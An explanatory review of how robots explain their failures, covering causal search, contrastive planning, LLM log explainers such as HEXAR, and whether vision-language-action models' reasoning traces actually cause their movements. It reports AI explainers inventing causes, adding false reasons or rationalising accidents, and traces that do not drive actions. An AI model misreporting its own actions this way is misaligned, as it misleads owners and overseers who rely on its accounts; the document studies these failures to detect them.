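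| None (what happened) | 2 s | 2.5 m | Clear | No |
| Maria is closer | 2 s | 1 m | Clear | No |
| Something is in the way | 2 s | 2.5 m | Blocked | No |
| The robot sees her for longer | 3 s | 2.5 m | Clear | Yes |

Only the last change produces a request for help, so the robot can say, "I didn't ask Maria because I saw her for only 2 seconds. If I had seen her for 3, I would have asked." If she had been 6 metres away, no single change would have led the robot to ask. The program would then have tried pairs of changes, found that 3 seconds and 4 metres together were enough, and given both reasons.

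The 3-second rule is a cause too, because with a limit of 2 seconds the robot would have asked. The search will find it only if the designer made the limit a variable. The test values also matter. A program that tried only 0, 2, 5 and 10 seconds would report that the robot would have asked after 5 seconds. That is true, but Maria would overestimate how long she had to stand still. If the owner then asks why the robot saw her for only 2 seconds, the program can run the same search on that variable and perhaps find that someone walked in front of the camera.

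The model usually errs by leaving something out. If it has no variable for the charger, the search can never return the charger as a cause, and one missing arrow can hide everything behind it. A wrong rule would be worse, since the search would then report a false cause as if it were certain. The method also assumes that the same conditions always lead to the same result, which is often untrue of real cameras and wheels. Love and colleagues call this assumption probably their biggest limitation.

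They tested the program in simulation by altering one starting condition, waiting for the robot's behaviour to change, and asking the program about the first difference. They then checked whether its reasons included the altered condition. In 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, the alteration changed the behaviour 687 times, and the program identified it every time. It also identified the altered condition in all 196 usable cases from a larger simulation, in which a robot leads someone through a memory exercise. Two language models given the same information did far worse on the memory exercise. Depending on the instructions, the small model phi4 identified the altered condition in 6 or 20 per cent of cases, and the larger deepseek-r1 in 45 or 53 per cent. In 349 of its 385 usable runs, phi4 cited at least one nonexistent variable.

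The program had two advantages that make its perfect score less impressive. The researchers gave it the rules that governed the simulation, which made failure unlikely, and nobody can supply such rules for a real living room. They also counted an answer as correct if the altered condition appeared anywhere in the program's list of reasons. In the memory exercise, that list averaged nearly 10 reasons and reached 37, whereas one version of the instructions allowed the language models only one. An owner who asks about coffee does not want 37 reasons, so the robot still needs a way to choose among them.

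### Putting the user's alternative into the plan

People also question a robot's choices when nothing has failed. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for robots that use a planner to schedule their actions. The method adds the user's alternative to the original planning problem as a requirement and runs the same planner again. It then checks that the new plan obeys the original rules and shows the user both plans with the differences marked.

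The method changes only the planning problem, so the planner needs no changes. To force an action into the plan, the method adds a new fact, "this action has been done", to the goal. Only the action can make that fact true, so any plan that reaches the goal must include the action. To delay an action, the method makes it require a permission that becomes available only at the chosen time.

In a warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry put pallets on shelves. Tom prepares a shelf 8 minutes into a 20-minute plan, although Jerry won't need it until near the end. A user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least 8 minutes later. In a new plan that meets this condition, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17 and gets in Jerry's way, so the answer is that waiting would have delayed the delivery by 7.5 minutes.

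This is true of the two plans, but it may not describe how the planner arrived at the first one, since the planner may never have evaluated a later time. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process. A robot that uses the method should therefore say "doing it later would have taken longer", not "I did it early because I compared the two".

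Sometimes the user's alternative is better than the robot's plan. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly chosen requirements to standard planning problems, many of the new plans for the harder problems were better than the originals. The robot should then admit that the user's way is quicker. For 86 of the 840 altered problems, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. A plan may still exist in such cases, so the robot should say that it couldn't find one, not that the alternative is impossible.

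Contrastive planning would do little to explain what went wrong with the coffee robot, because its plan was sensible and the trouble came in carrying it out. If the planner has no information about chargers, forcing "drive to the kitchen" into the plan produces the plan the robot already had. The method also requires the user to phrase the alternative in terms the planner uses, so it can't answer "Why weren't you more careful?" It probably suits people who already know the options. In a study by Krarup and colleagues, 15 participants saw three planning scenarios and asked 168 questions, 157 of them why-questions. Why-questions made up less than 10 per cent of those that Wachowiak and colleagues collected from people asked about household robots.

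*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in robots, ranks methods on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose steps are seeing, doing and imagining. It puts an early behaviour-tree explainer on the middle step, doing, because the explainer accounts for actions from the current situation. Contrastive planning is on the top step, imagining, because it works out what would have happened otherwise. By that standard, the causal search also belongs on the top step, although it starts from a behaviour tree.

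### Ranking the inputs to a decision

Some modules simply take in data and return a choice. The TIAGo robot from the charger case can recommend a pizza based on the ingredients in the house. To explain a recommendation, its software runs LIME, a widely used program that ranks a decision's inputs by how much they mattered.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as ingredient lists with an item or two missing, and records what the recommender outputs for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results that gives each ingredient a weight. The robot names the ingredient with the largest weight, as in "I suggested a margherita mainly because you have mozzarella."

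The formula is an approximation, and it can mislead when ingredients matter in combination. If the recommender suggests a Hawaiian pizza only when there is both ham and pineapple, the formula divides the weight between them, and a robot that names only the top ingredient gives half the reason. The approximation was also unnecessary here, because the recommender is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks. A program could have read out the exact checks that led to the choice. The robot's designers seem to have used LIME mainly to show that their system could work with many kinds of explainer. LIME makes more sense for a module whose inner workings nobody can read.

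### Giving the logs to a language model

All the methods above except LIME need someone to describe the robot's structure in a form that a program can search. A language model can work from just the logs and the question, which makes it attractive for a robot with many parts. Love and colleagues report that a 2024 system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues passes all the robot's logs to a language model, and that its developers tested it only on navigation. RACCOON, a 2025 system, first selects the modules that seem relevant and passes only their information to the model.

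Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) found in *REFLECT* that selecting what to show the language model makes a considerable difference. Their system converts camera images, sound and the robot's own state into text at several levels of detail. For each subgoal, such as "put the pot on the fourth burner", it first gives the model a short summary of the scene at the end and asks whether the robot succeeded. At the first "no", the system retrieves the more detailed history up to that moment and asks what caused the failure. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, it asks what was wrong with the plan.

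In one example, the robot tries to put a pot on the burner at 44 seconds, but its gripper is empty. The history shows that it dropped the pot at 36 seconds, and the model correctly gives this as the cause. A system that looked only at the moment of failure would have reported an empty gripper.

Human judges rated 88.4 per cent of REFLECT's explanations of simulated execution failures correct and informative. When the researchers gave the same model the whole summary at once, the figure fell to 46.5 per cent. The model did better with only the short subgoal summaries, at 76.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues had injected the failures themselves, and the simulator supplied exact information about which objects were present. Performance was slightly lower with real cameras.

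A model that works from a summary can't explain an event the summary leaves out. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, which turns a home robot's data into a running narration. RONAR selects key moments by detecting changes in the camera image, the robot's joints and the current step of the plan. The recordings averaged 1,018 frames each, and the best filtering setting reported kept 251 frames and captured 74 per cent of the failures. For the other failures, the language model would have to rely on what came before and after, and could easily fill the gap with a plausible guess.

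A language model that explains a robot's action from its log typically errs by giving a cause that fits the other events, whether or not the log contains it. Unlike a causal model, which returns nothing when its search fails, a language model nearly always returns an answer.

### Matching the explainer to the module

The charger case comes from HEXAR, a January 2026 system that combines these methods. Love and colleagues gave each of the TIAGo's five modules its own explainer and added a selector to choose which explainer should answer. They then staged 20 situations in a studio apartment.

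| Module | How HEXAR looks for the cause | Situations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step | 4 |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, minus repetitive entries | 6 |
| Asking a person for help | A counterfactual search in a causal model | 8 |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to speak | 1 |
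| Pizza recommender | LIME | 1 |

The selector first checks the robot's most recent plan. If a step failed, it calls the explainer for the module responsible, and if the plan itself was invalid, it calls the planner's explainer. If it finds neither problem, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question. In the coffee case, the drive to the kitchen failed, so the question goes to the navigation explainer, which finds the charger in its logs.

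Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two alternatives. In one, a single language model read all the logs and settings. In the other, all five explainers answered every question, and a language model merged their answers. They gave the robot three versions of the instruction in each situation, which made 60 recordings. They asked three questions about each recording, ranging from "What happened?" to more specific ones, so each system produced 180 explanations.

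Three of the researchers checked whether each explanation included the root cause, which they had written down in advance, and whether it contained anything false about the failure or the task. They counted an explanation as accurate only if it included the root cause and contained nothing false. The fourth row below is the first row minus the third.

| | HEXAR | One model reading everything | All explainers merged |
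|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause, nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Named the cause but added something false | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| Mean time to produce | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The two alternatives were about equally accurate overall, but they made different errors. The single model often missed the cause altogether, while the merged version nearly always found it but added something false in a quarter of all its answers.

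In the charger case, HEXAR answered, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." The merged version also mentioned the charger but added "my plan was incorrect", claiming the robot had headed for the living room before collecting the coffee from the kitchen. The plan contained no such mistake. An owner who unplugged the robot would see it set off, and would then have some reason to believe the false claim about the plan too.

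HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, a robot's plan to deliver a book left out the trip to the living room. When asked why the robot hadn't gone there, HEXAR consulted the navigation explainer, which had nothing relevant in its logs, and replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question." That answer was reasonable, and much better than inventing an obstacle.

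The rounded percentages imply that HEXAR missed the root cause five or six times, and that in all of those cases, or all but one, it said something false instead of reporting that it hadn't found the cause.

### Why extra context leads to false statements

Love and colleagues trace most of the merged version's false additions to the planner's explainer. An owner who asks "Why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong. The planner's explainer has the plan but no navigation logs, so it can look for a fault only in the plan. A language model can nearly always find something to criticise in a plan, even a good one.

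The model that merged the answers was instructed to keep only what was relevant. This was the wrong test, because a false report of an error in the plan would still seem highly relevant. A model that reads only the explainers' answers cannot check whether they are true.

Some false statements would get through even if every explainer were fairly reliable. If each of the five independently had a 7 per cent chance of saying something false, and the merged answer kept everything, the chance of at least one false statement would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30 per cent. The real errors were not spread this evenly, but the calculation shows why consulting more explainers is not automatically safer.

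A single model that reads everything probably has a similar problem. Robot logs contain many warnings and retries that don't affect the outcome, and a language model can write a convincing explanation that blames any of them. Choosing the module first rules out most of these false causes. REFLECT's results, which come from a different group, also support this, but REFLECT also broke the task into smaller questions, which may explain part of its improvement.

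Selecting only one explainer can leave out a cause when a failure has two. If the robot is plugged in and also can't find anyone to hand the cup to, an owner who hears only about the charger will unplug the robot and watch it fail again. HEXAR's general design lets the selector call several explainers, but their answers then have to be merged, which could bring back the false additions.

### How much the HEXAR figures prove

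The researchers staged the faults themselves by shortening time limits, putting obstacles in the robot's way and inserting faulty plans. This was the only practical way to know the true cause of every failure, but it also meant they knew what kinds of fault the explainers would face. The speech explainer can report only one problem, which was also the only speech situation in the test. The navigation explainer's instructions included many examples of what can go wrong. The 97 per cent therefore applies to faults that the designers had anticipated. A wheel slipping on a wet floor might leave no trace that any of the five explainers could recognise.

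The selector also relies on modules to report their own failures. If the gripper closed without grasping anything and its software recorded a success, the selector would find no failed step and would have to rely on the wording of the question. The researchers acknowledge that the modules in their test depended on one another relatively little. In a system with more dependencies, the module that fails may often not be the one that caused the failure.

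The choice of situations probably helped HEXAR as well. The single language model was competitive on navigation, planning and the two simple modules, and did badly mainly on requests for help. Those requests made up 8 of the 20 situations and were the ones HEXAR had a purpose-built causal model for. A robot with different skills might show a smaller gap. The 180 answers came from only 20 situations, so they are not 180 independent tests.

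All three markers were co-authors of the paper. They worked separately, without being told which system had produced each answer, and disagreed on about 1 per cent of the marks. This suggests they marked consistently, but people who designed a system together may share the same idea of a good answer, and they could perhaps recognise a merged answer by its length. The study shows that HEXAR's answers were mostly true by the researchers' standard, but no untrained users took part, so it doesn't show whether an owner would understand a term such as "autonomous navigation".

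The most serious doubt concerns the language model, phi4, which every system in the comparison used. It is a sensible choice for a household robot because it can run on a home computer with a good graphics card, so the logs can stay in the house. But phi4 also did badly in the memory-exercise test, where a model about twice its size found the altered condition far more often. A stronger model reading everything would probably close some of the gap with HEXAR, though these results don't show how much. HEXAR's speed advantage would be more likely to last, because it has less to read.

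There is little independent evidence on HEXAR. The causal-search study shares three authors with it. A newer system, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), explains a robot's movements from camera images and its predicted path. It covers only one function, so it could serve as one of HEXAR's explainers, but it doesn't test whether choosing among explainers works. Results from two groups support the broader claim that a language model explains a robot better when it is given only the relevant part of the record. That claim is probably right, though the exact figures come from one robot in one apartment.

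## Finding the cause in a robot run by one learned model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does nearly everything in a single calculation, so it has few separate nodes or modules to which a failure can be traced. Engineers can record its inputs and outputs, but the steps in between are arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

### How a VLA turns an image into movement

DeepThinkVLA, a research model for robot arms, follows the usual steps. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of the model converts the camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The instruction, such as "turn on the stove", enters as text tokens. The model then produces a block of ten small movements, each made up of seven numbers: three shift the hand, three rotate it and one sets the gripper. The robot carries out the block, takes a new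 picture and repeats the cycle.

Engineers train such a model on recordings of successful demonstrations, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the recorded movements (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Do What You Say*). Any internal rule that reproduces those movements satisfies this training. If the robot in the recordings always stayed still while a cable was attached, the model may learn to stay still when there is a cable, or when the robot is facing a wall socket. Both rules fit the recordings, and neither is written as a line of code.

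This is why a VLA's log can hold only the images, the instruction and the motor commands, not the reasons for those commands. The log can still show when the cause lies outside the model, as when the base does not respond to a command to drive.

If the model itself produced the odd behaviour, an explanation can draw on three sources. A second model can generate a description of the behaviour from video afterwards. Some VLAs generate a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the next step, before the robot moves. Engineers can also inspect the model's internal activity.

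### Narrating the video afterwards

A narrating model can establish what the camera shows, for example that the gripper closed on the butter, not the soup, which is enough to answer many of the factual questions owners ask. But it has no access to the calculation that moved the arm, so any reason it gives is a guess based on the camera images. It would give the same narration for two robots that stopped in the same place for different reasons.

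Reasoning traces have the same weakness, because developers often use narrations to teach models to write them. Wu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's language model, watch videos of demonstrations and write a plan for each stage, then checked the plans by hand. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) also used Gemini, this time for driving. They gave it a camera image with the car's actual path drawn on it, a view of the path from above, and a chart of the car's speed over the next six seconds. Gemini had to justify the manoeuvre by what was in the scene, without mentioning the path or the chart.

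These justifications therefore depend on knowing what the driver did, but they read as if they came before the action. Many are probably right, since a driver who slows down at a red light is usually slowing for the light. Still, a model trained on them learns to write explanations that an onlooker would find reasonable, which may differ from what causes the car's actions.

### What developers claim for reasoning traces

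Unlike a narration, a trace can be a cause of the robot's movements, because the model writes the trace first and then uses it as part of the input for producing them. DeepThinkVLA's trace for the stove task gives the location of the stove and its knob, records that the arm is in position, and ends with the next step, turning the knob.

According to Trinh and colleagues, the work that introduced such models presented traces as a way for people to understand and correct a robot's plan. They cite an early system, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, whose success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent when its developers rewrote the trace using human feedback. The chip company NVIDIA makes similar claims for Alpamayo, its family of driving models, whose traces it calls chains of causation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues note in *VLADriveBench* (2026) that NVIDIA reports internal measurements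 of how well the traces match the actions but hasn't published its method. According to Foutter and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics also reasons before acting.

The correction experiment is evidence that a trace can change what a robot does. But an owner would want the trace to give the reason for an ordinary movement, and the experiment doesn't show that an unedited trace does that.

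### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, writing about the scene might help a model locate the lane markings, even if the reason it gives for changing lanes has no effect on whether it changes lanes.

To see whether the two go together, the researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. Only one version had gone through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the versions' reasoning differed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path came closer to the one the car had driven.

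The extra training improved the car's sideways position most reliably when the reasoning had improved too. But the path often got better when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so something other than better reasoning must have caused those improvements. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which is fair given 200 samples divided into six groups. The doubts about Alpamayo come partly from its maker, NVIDIA, where one of the paper's senior authors works.

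They then define faithfulness strictly, by what must happen when someone changes the trace. Suppose the trace ends with the decision "keep lane", and someone overwrites it with "turn right" before the model produces the path. If the trace is faithful, the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original decision by another route.

An ordinary reasoning VLA computes p(path | image, trace), the probability of each path given the image and the trace. The strict definition requires it to compute p(path | decision) instead, where the decision is the last step of the trace. The earlier steps must form a similar chain, in which the scene description depends on the image, the justification on the description, and the decision on the justification.

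Taken literally, this is too strict for a useful car. The words "turn right" don't describe the curve of the road, so a car steered by them alone would soon leave it. A more workable version would use the trace to choose the manoeuvre and the image to carry it out. But a model that has the image for carrying out the manoeuvre can also use it to choose the manoeuvre.

### Five consistency checks

Overwriting every trace to test it is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues use five checks that need only the finished output. They trained a smaller model, a critic called Pinocchio, to estimate whether each pair of steps is consistent. They then rewarded a driving model for passing Pinocchio's checks as well as for driving accurately. They compared this model with one rewarded only for an accurate path and another rewarded for matching reference reasoning and driving. All three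 models were trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table gives the share of outputs that passed each check in the German scenes.

| Check | Accurate path only | Matching the reference | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the scene description fit the image? | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Does the justification follow from the scene? | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
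| Does the decision fit the justification? | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Does the path carry out the decision? | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Does the path fit the justification? | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The gains of 4 and 18 per cent that the paper highlights come from the last row and are percentage points. Most of the advantage over the model trained to match the reference comes from the two checks on the path. Accuracy was slightly lower, with an average path error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the model trained only on accuracy.

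Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that a faithful model would pass all five checks. If each step depends only on the one before, everything in a later step must have come through the earlier ones, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. But a model could also pass by writing a consistent trace while computing its path separately, and the trace would then be a rationalisation even though it came first. Passing the checks is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as the researchers acknowledge.

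Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the proof assumes that each step in a faithful model follows sensibly from the last. Suppose a car stops because its trace mentions an animal that isn't there. The trace fails the first check, but "I stopped because I detected an animal" is the true explanation. Something like this happened when Nguyen and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator unlike its training footage. The car got stuck on an empty suburban road in all four trials, while its traces described nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the traces with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. A passenger would learn more from that false trace than from a sensible one that had no effect on the car.

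Gemini wrote the example reasoning, labelled the data that trained Pinocchio and judged the final outputs, so a model could have scored higher partly by matching Gemini's preferences. Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. But for the second check, Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so the link between the description and the justification went largely untested.

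The other headline result, a 1.6-fold better response to unusual hazards, is much weaker. Gemini edited a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 driving scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), against about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The Pinocchio model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent. So in at least one scene in eight, the car reacted to the hazard but its reasoning did not address it, even after training meant to make the two agree.

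Foutter and colleagues also list as a limitation that they compared predicted paths with recordings. The models never drove, so small errors could not build up.

### Checking movements against the plan

Wu and colleagues found that robot arms, too, can move in ways that don't match their written plans. On familiar tasks, their model's plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow them. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup while the gripper reached for the cream cheese. If the owner asked why it did that and the robot answered with its plan, the answer wouldn't explain the movement.

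Their remedy, SEAL, checks the movements before the robot makes them. After writing the next step of its plan, the model generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A second model, GPT-4o, uses an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image to judge whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

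SEAL succeeded on 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 per cent. Changing the camera angle and background lowered every method's success rate, but SEAL still succeeded 45 per cent of the time, over 17 per cent ahead of the next best. These tests ran in simulation, where the predicted outcomes were nearly perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The check also can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudged fine contact between gripper and object.

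SEAL shows that the movements fit the plan, but not that the plan produced them inside the VLA. The check does give the plan some influence over what the robot as a whole does. If the plan had named the butter, the check would have rejected the sequences that ended with soup. "I picked up the soup because that was the next step in my plan" is therefore more trustworthy from a robot with SEAL than from one running the same model without it. The answer still doesn't explain why the model chose that plan.

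### What happens when researchers overwrite the trace

Several groups have carried out the intervention that the strict definition describes. Nguyen and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars at Uber, compared it with the easier method of checking whether trace and action agree. ORION, a driving model that answers a series of questions about the scene before it acts, had the highest agreement, at 74 to 100 per cent depending on the situation.

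The researchers then took a trace that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The trace shortened the predicted path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. So ORION's text influences the car, but not through its meaning. A passenger who saw the car slow down whenever the text called for slowing would reasonably but wrongly take the text as the reason.

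Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its own traces less often but changed with their meaning. When the inserted text described a stopped car on the empty road, the model braked and after 5.9 seconds had travelled 20 metres less than normal. Text about accelerating lengthened its predicted path slightly. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are probably upper bounds, because the unfamiliar simulator weakened the model's vision.

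Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its traces. They built a monitor that detects when a trace is going wrong and steers the model towards better wording, without changing the model. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. This drop is better evidence that the wording mattered than the car's response to statements about braking. The car slowed more in total after those statements, but there were more than twice as many of them, and if the total covers them all, it amounts to a tiny change per statement.

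The same method made DeepThinkVLA's traces more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about 78 per cent. When a trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be consistent with the trace, since the arm has to reach an object before the gripper can grasp it. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the trace. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86 per cent of the time with its own traces, 89 per cent with correct ones, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with none, but these differences could be due to chance.

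Trinh and colleagues nevertheless got a large effect by changing the trace in the same model. They first gave it instructions that named the wrong object, which cut its success rate from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the trace the model would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3 per cent and improved on all ten tasks. They had predicted a nearly complete recovery, so the trace affected the robot's behaviour less than they expected. A wrong trace can also cause errors when the instruction is right.

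The two results are probably compatible. Trinh and colleagues used a scene where ten different tasks were possible, so after they changed the instruction, only the inserted trace named the right goal. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was correct and the model didn't need the trace. A home robot usually has a correct instruction too. When its owner asks for coffee, the trace mostly repeats the request, so it is a poor guide to why the robot did something odd along the way.

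Results for driving models conflict more directly. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning traces of four models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. For each edit that changed the meaning, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording alone. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls the reasoning "functionally decorative" and reports that traces calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion.

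Part of the disagreement over Alpamayo comes from comparing the trace's effect with that of blanking the cameras. Blanking them is an extreme change, and a much smaller effect can still decide whether a car brakes. Visual conditions also matter, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a trace's influence depended on how prominent the obstacle was in the image. Alpamayo's trace probably has some influence when the view is unclear and less when it is clear.

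### Looking inside the model

If the movements don't come from the trace, engineers can look for their source in the model's internal activity. For example, they can train a probe, a small program that reads a particular fact from that activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover what the instruction referred to with over 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers concluded that the problem arose later, between understanding the instruction and acting on it.

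A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) applies this distinction to driving. It examines first whether a hazard registers inside the model, and then whether that information affects the path. The distinction matters to a passenger because "I didn't detect the cyclist" and "I detected the cyclist but it didn't affect my steering" are different explanations of the same near miss, and a video can't show which is true.

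To show that a model's internal activity affects what the robot does, researchers have to change that activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction. The researchers strengthened these patterns while the robot ran, which changed its behaviour without retraining the model. In another technique, activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run into another to see whether the action changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) uses activation patching to study how two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, process changes in wording. According to the paper, nobody had previously examined this systematically inside a VLA.

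Internal inspection comes closest to observing the cause itself, but it is far from giving an owner an answer. Someone has to interpret each pattern, and a name like "speed" is part of that interpretation. Summarizing the activity can also lose important information. The October 2026 paper cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging the activity across tokens destroyed information the actions needed, although the reconstruction looked accurate. Finally, "I slowed down because my slow pattern was active" only restates the question, so a useful answer would have to trace the pattern back to something in the room.

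### Training the trace or adding a check outside it

Some evidence supports the view that training can make traces faithful. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo R1, an earlier version without the training meant to align trace and action. They credit that training, but they also report that the newer model has a stronger language component and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. DeepThinkVLA was trained with a similar aim, yet in tests by Karnik and colleagues it did as well with gibberish in place of its trace.

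The opposing argument is that a model can bypass its reasoning trace as long as the image and the robot's recent motion also feed directly into its movements, and that training will favour the bypass whenever it is easier. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposes that driving models do this, planning mostly from the car's own speed and history. Its evidence comes partly from comparing models trained with and without reasoning. Manalu and colleagues object that this comparison can't show whether a particular trained model uses its trace, so they edited the traces directly.

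The second group seems right that in current designs the image can always influence the car's actions without going through the trace, and the first group seems right that training can change how much it does. Blocking that direct influence completely might also be unwise. If the trace wrongly describes the road as clear, passengers will still want the car to brake for the pedestrian in the image. But if the car can act against its trace, the trace will sometimes fail to explain what the car did.

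A third approach moves part of the decision out of the learned model. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a vision-language model outputs a description of the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light or the distance to the vehicle ahead. A separate planner proposes paths, and an explicit check removes or shortens any that conflict with the description. Whenever the check changes a path, the software can record which part of the description caused the change. The explanation "I stopped because I detected a red light" is then faithful even if the light was green, because the record shows that this detection shortened the path.

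The check restores something like a modular robot's log, but only for the decisions it affects. The planner's original choice among paths remains just as hard to explain. A limit based on the stated free distance helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and made driving worse in others. A home robot could use the same kind of check for a few rules that owners are likely to ask about, such as never driving while plugged in, and explain those refusals without consulting the learned model.

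## How a convincing explanation can be false

A good log makes a faithful answer possible, but the program that words the answer can still get it wrong. The table below shows six ways this could happen with a robot that fetches coffee.

| What goes wrong | What the robot tells its owner | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invents a cause because the log is silent | "I stopped in the hall to let someone pass." | It stopped, and nothing recorded why | No entry mentions a person, and the program gives much the same answer without the log |
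| It names a true condition that made no difference | "I was slow because the hall was dark." | The hall was dark, but the robot is equally slow in the light | A second trip with the lights on |
| It accepts a false assumption in the question | "I spilled the coffee because the cup was too full." | The cat knocked the cup over after the robot had left | The log shows a safe delivery, and the program also explains spills that testers made up |
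| It adds an untrue reason to a true one | "I was charging, and the kitchen door was shut." | It was charging, and the door was open | A separate check of each reason |
| It gives a respectable motive for an accident | "I put the cup on the floor so you wouldn't burn yourself." | The cup slipped | The plan has no step for putting the cup down, and the gripper was still trying to hold it |
| It leaves out a cause that embarrasses the maker | "I couldn't find your cup." | A faulty software update stopped it recognising cups | Robots without the update find the same cup |

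Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the relevant logs may make up an explanation. Checking the explanation against the log won't always expose an invented cause, such as a person in the hall, because a log that doesn't record why the robot stopped may not record whether anyone was there either. An easier test is to remove the log and ask the model again. If its answer barely changes, the answer probably didn't come from the log.

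The answers about the dark hall and the missing cup would pass a fact-check because both are true. Someone has to turn on the light and time the robot again to find out whether the darkness mattered. The faulty update is harder to discover because the maker decides what the log contains, and may leave out software versions without meaning to hide anything. The explanation program then can't mention the update, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as other owners' robots.

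A false reason is more believable next to a true one. An owner who sees the charging cable has some grounds for believing the remark about the door too. HEXAR's merged explainers made this kind of error in a quarter of their answers. The considerate motive for dropping a cup probably comes instead from the language model's training text. People mostly write about actions that someone took for a reason, so a model trained on their writing can produce a purpose for almost anything.

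### People explaining their own choices

People make some of these errors about their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and gave their reasons. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

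In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such tasks, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box. Those statements may well have been true, but they don't explain why students who had memorised "ocean-moon" named Tide more often than those who hadn't.

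People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students who read the description and students who didn't rated the extract's emotional impact almost identically. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it increased the impact.

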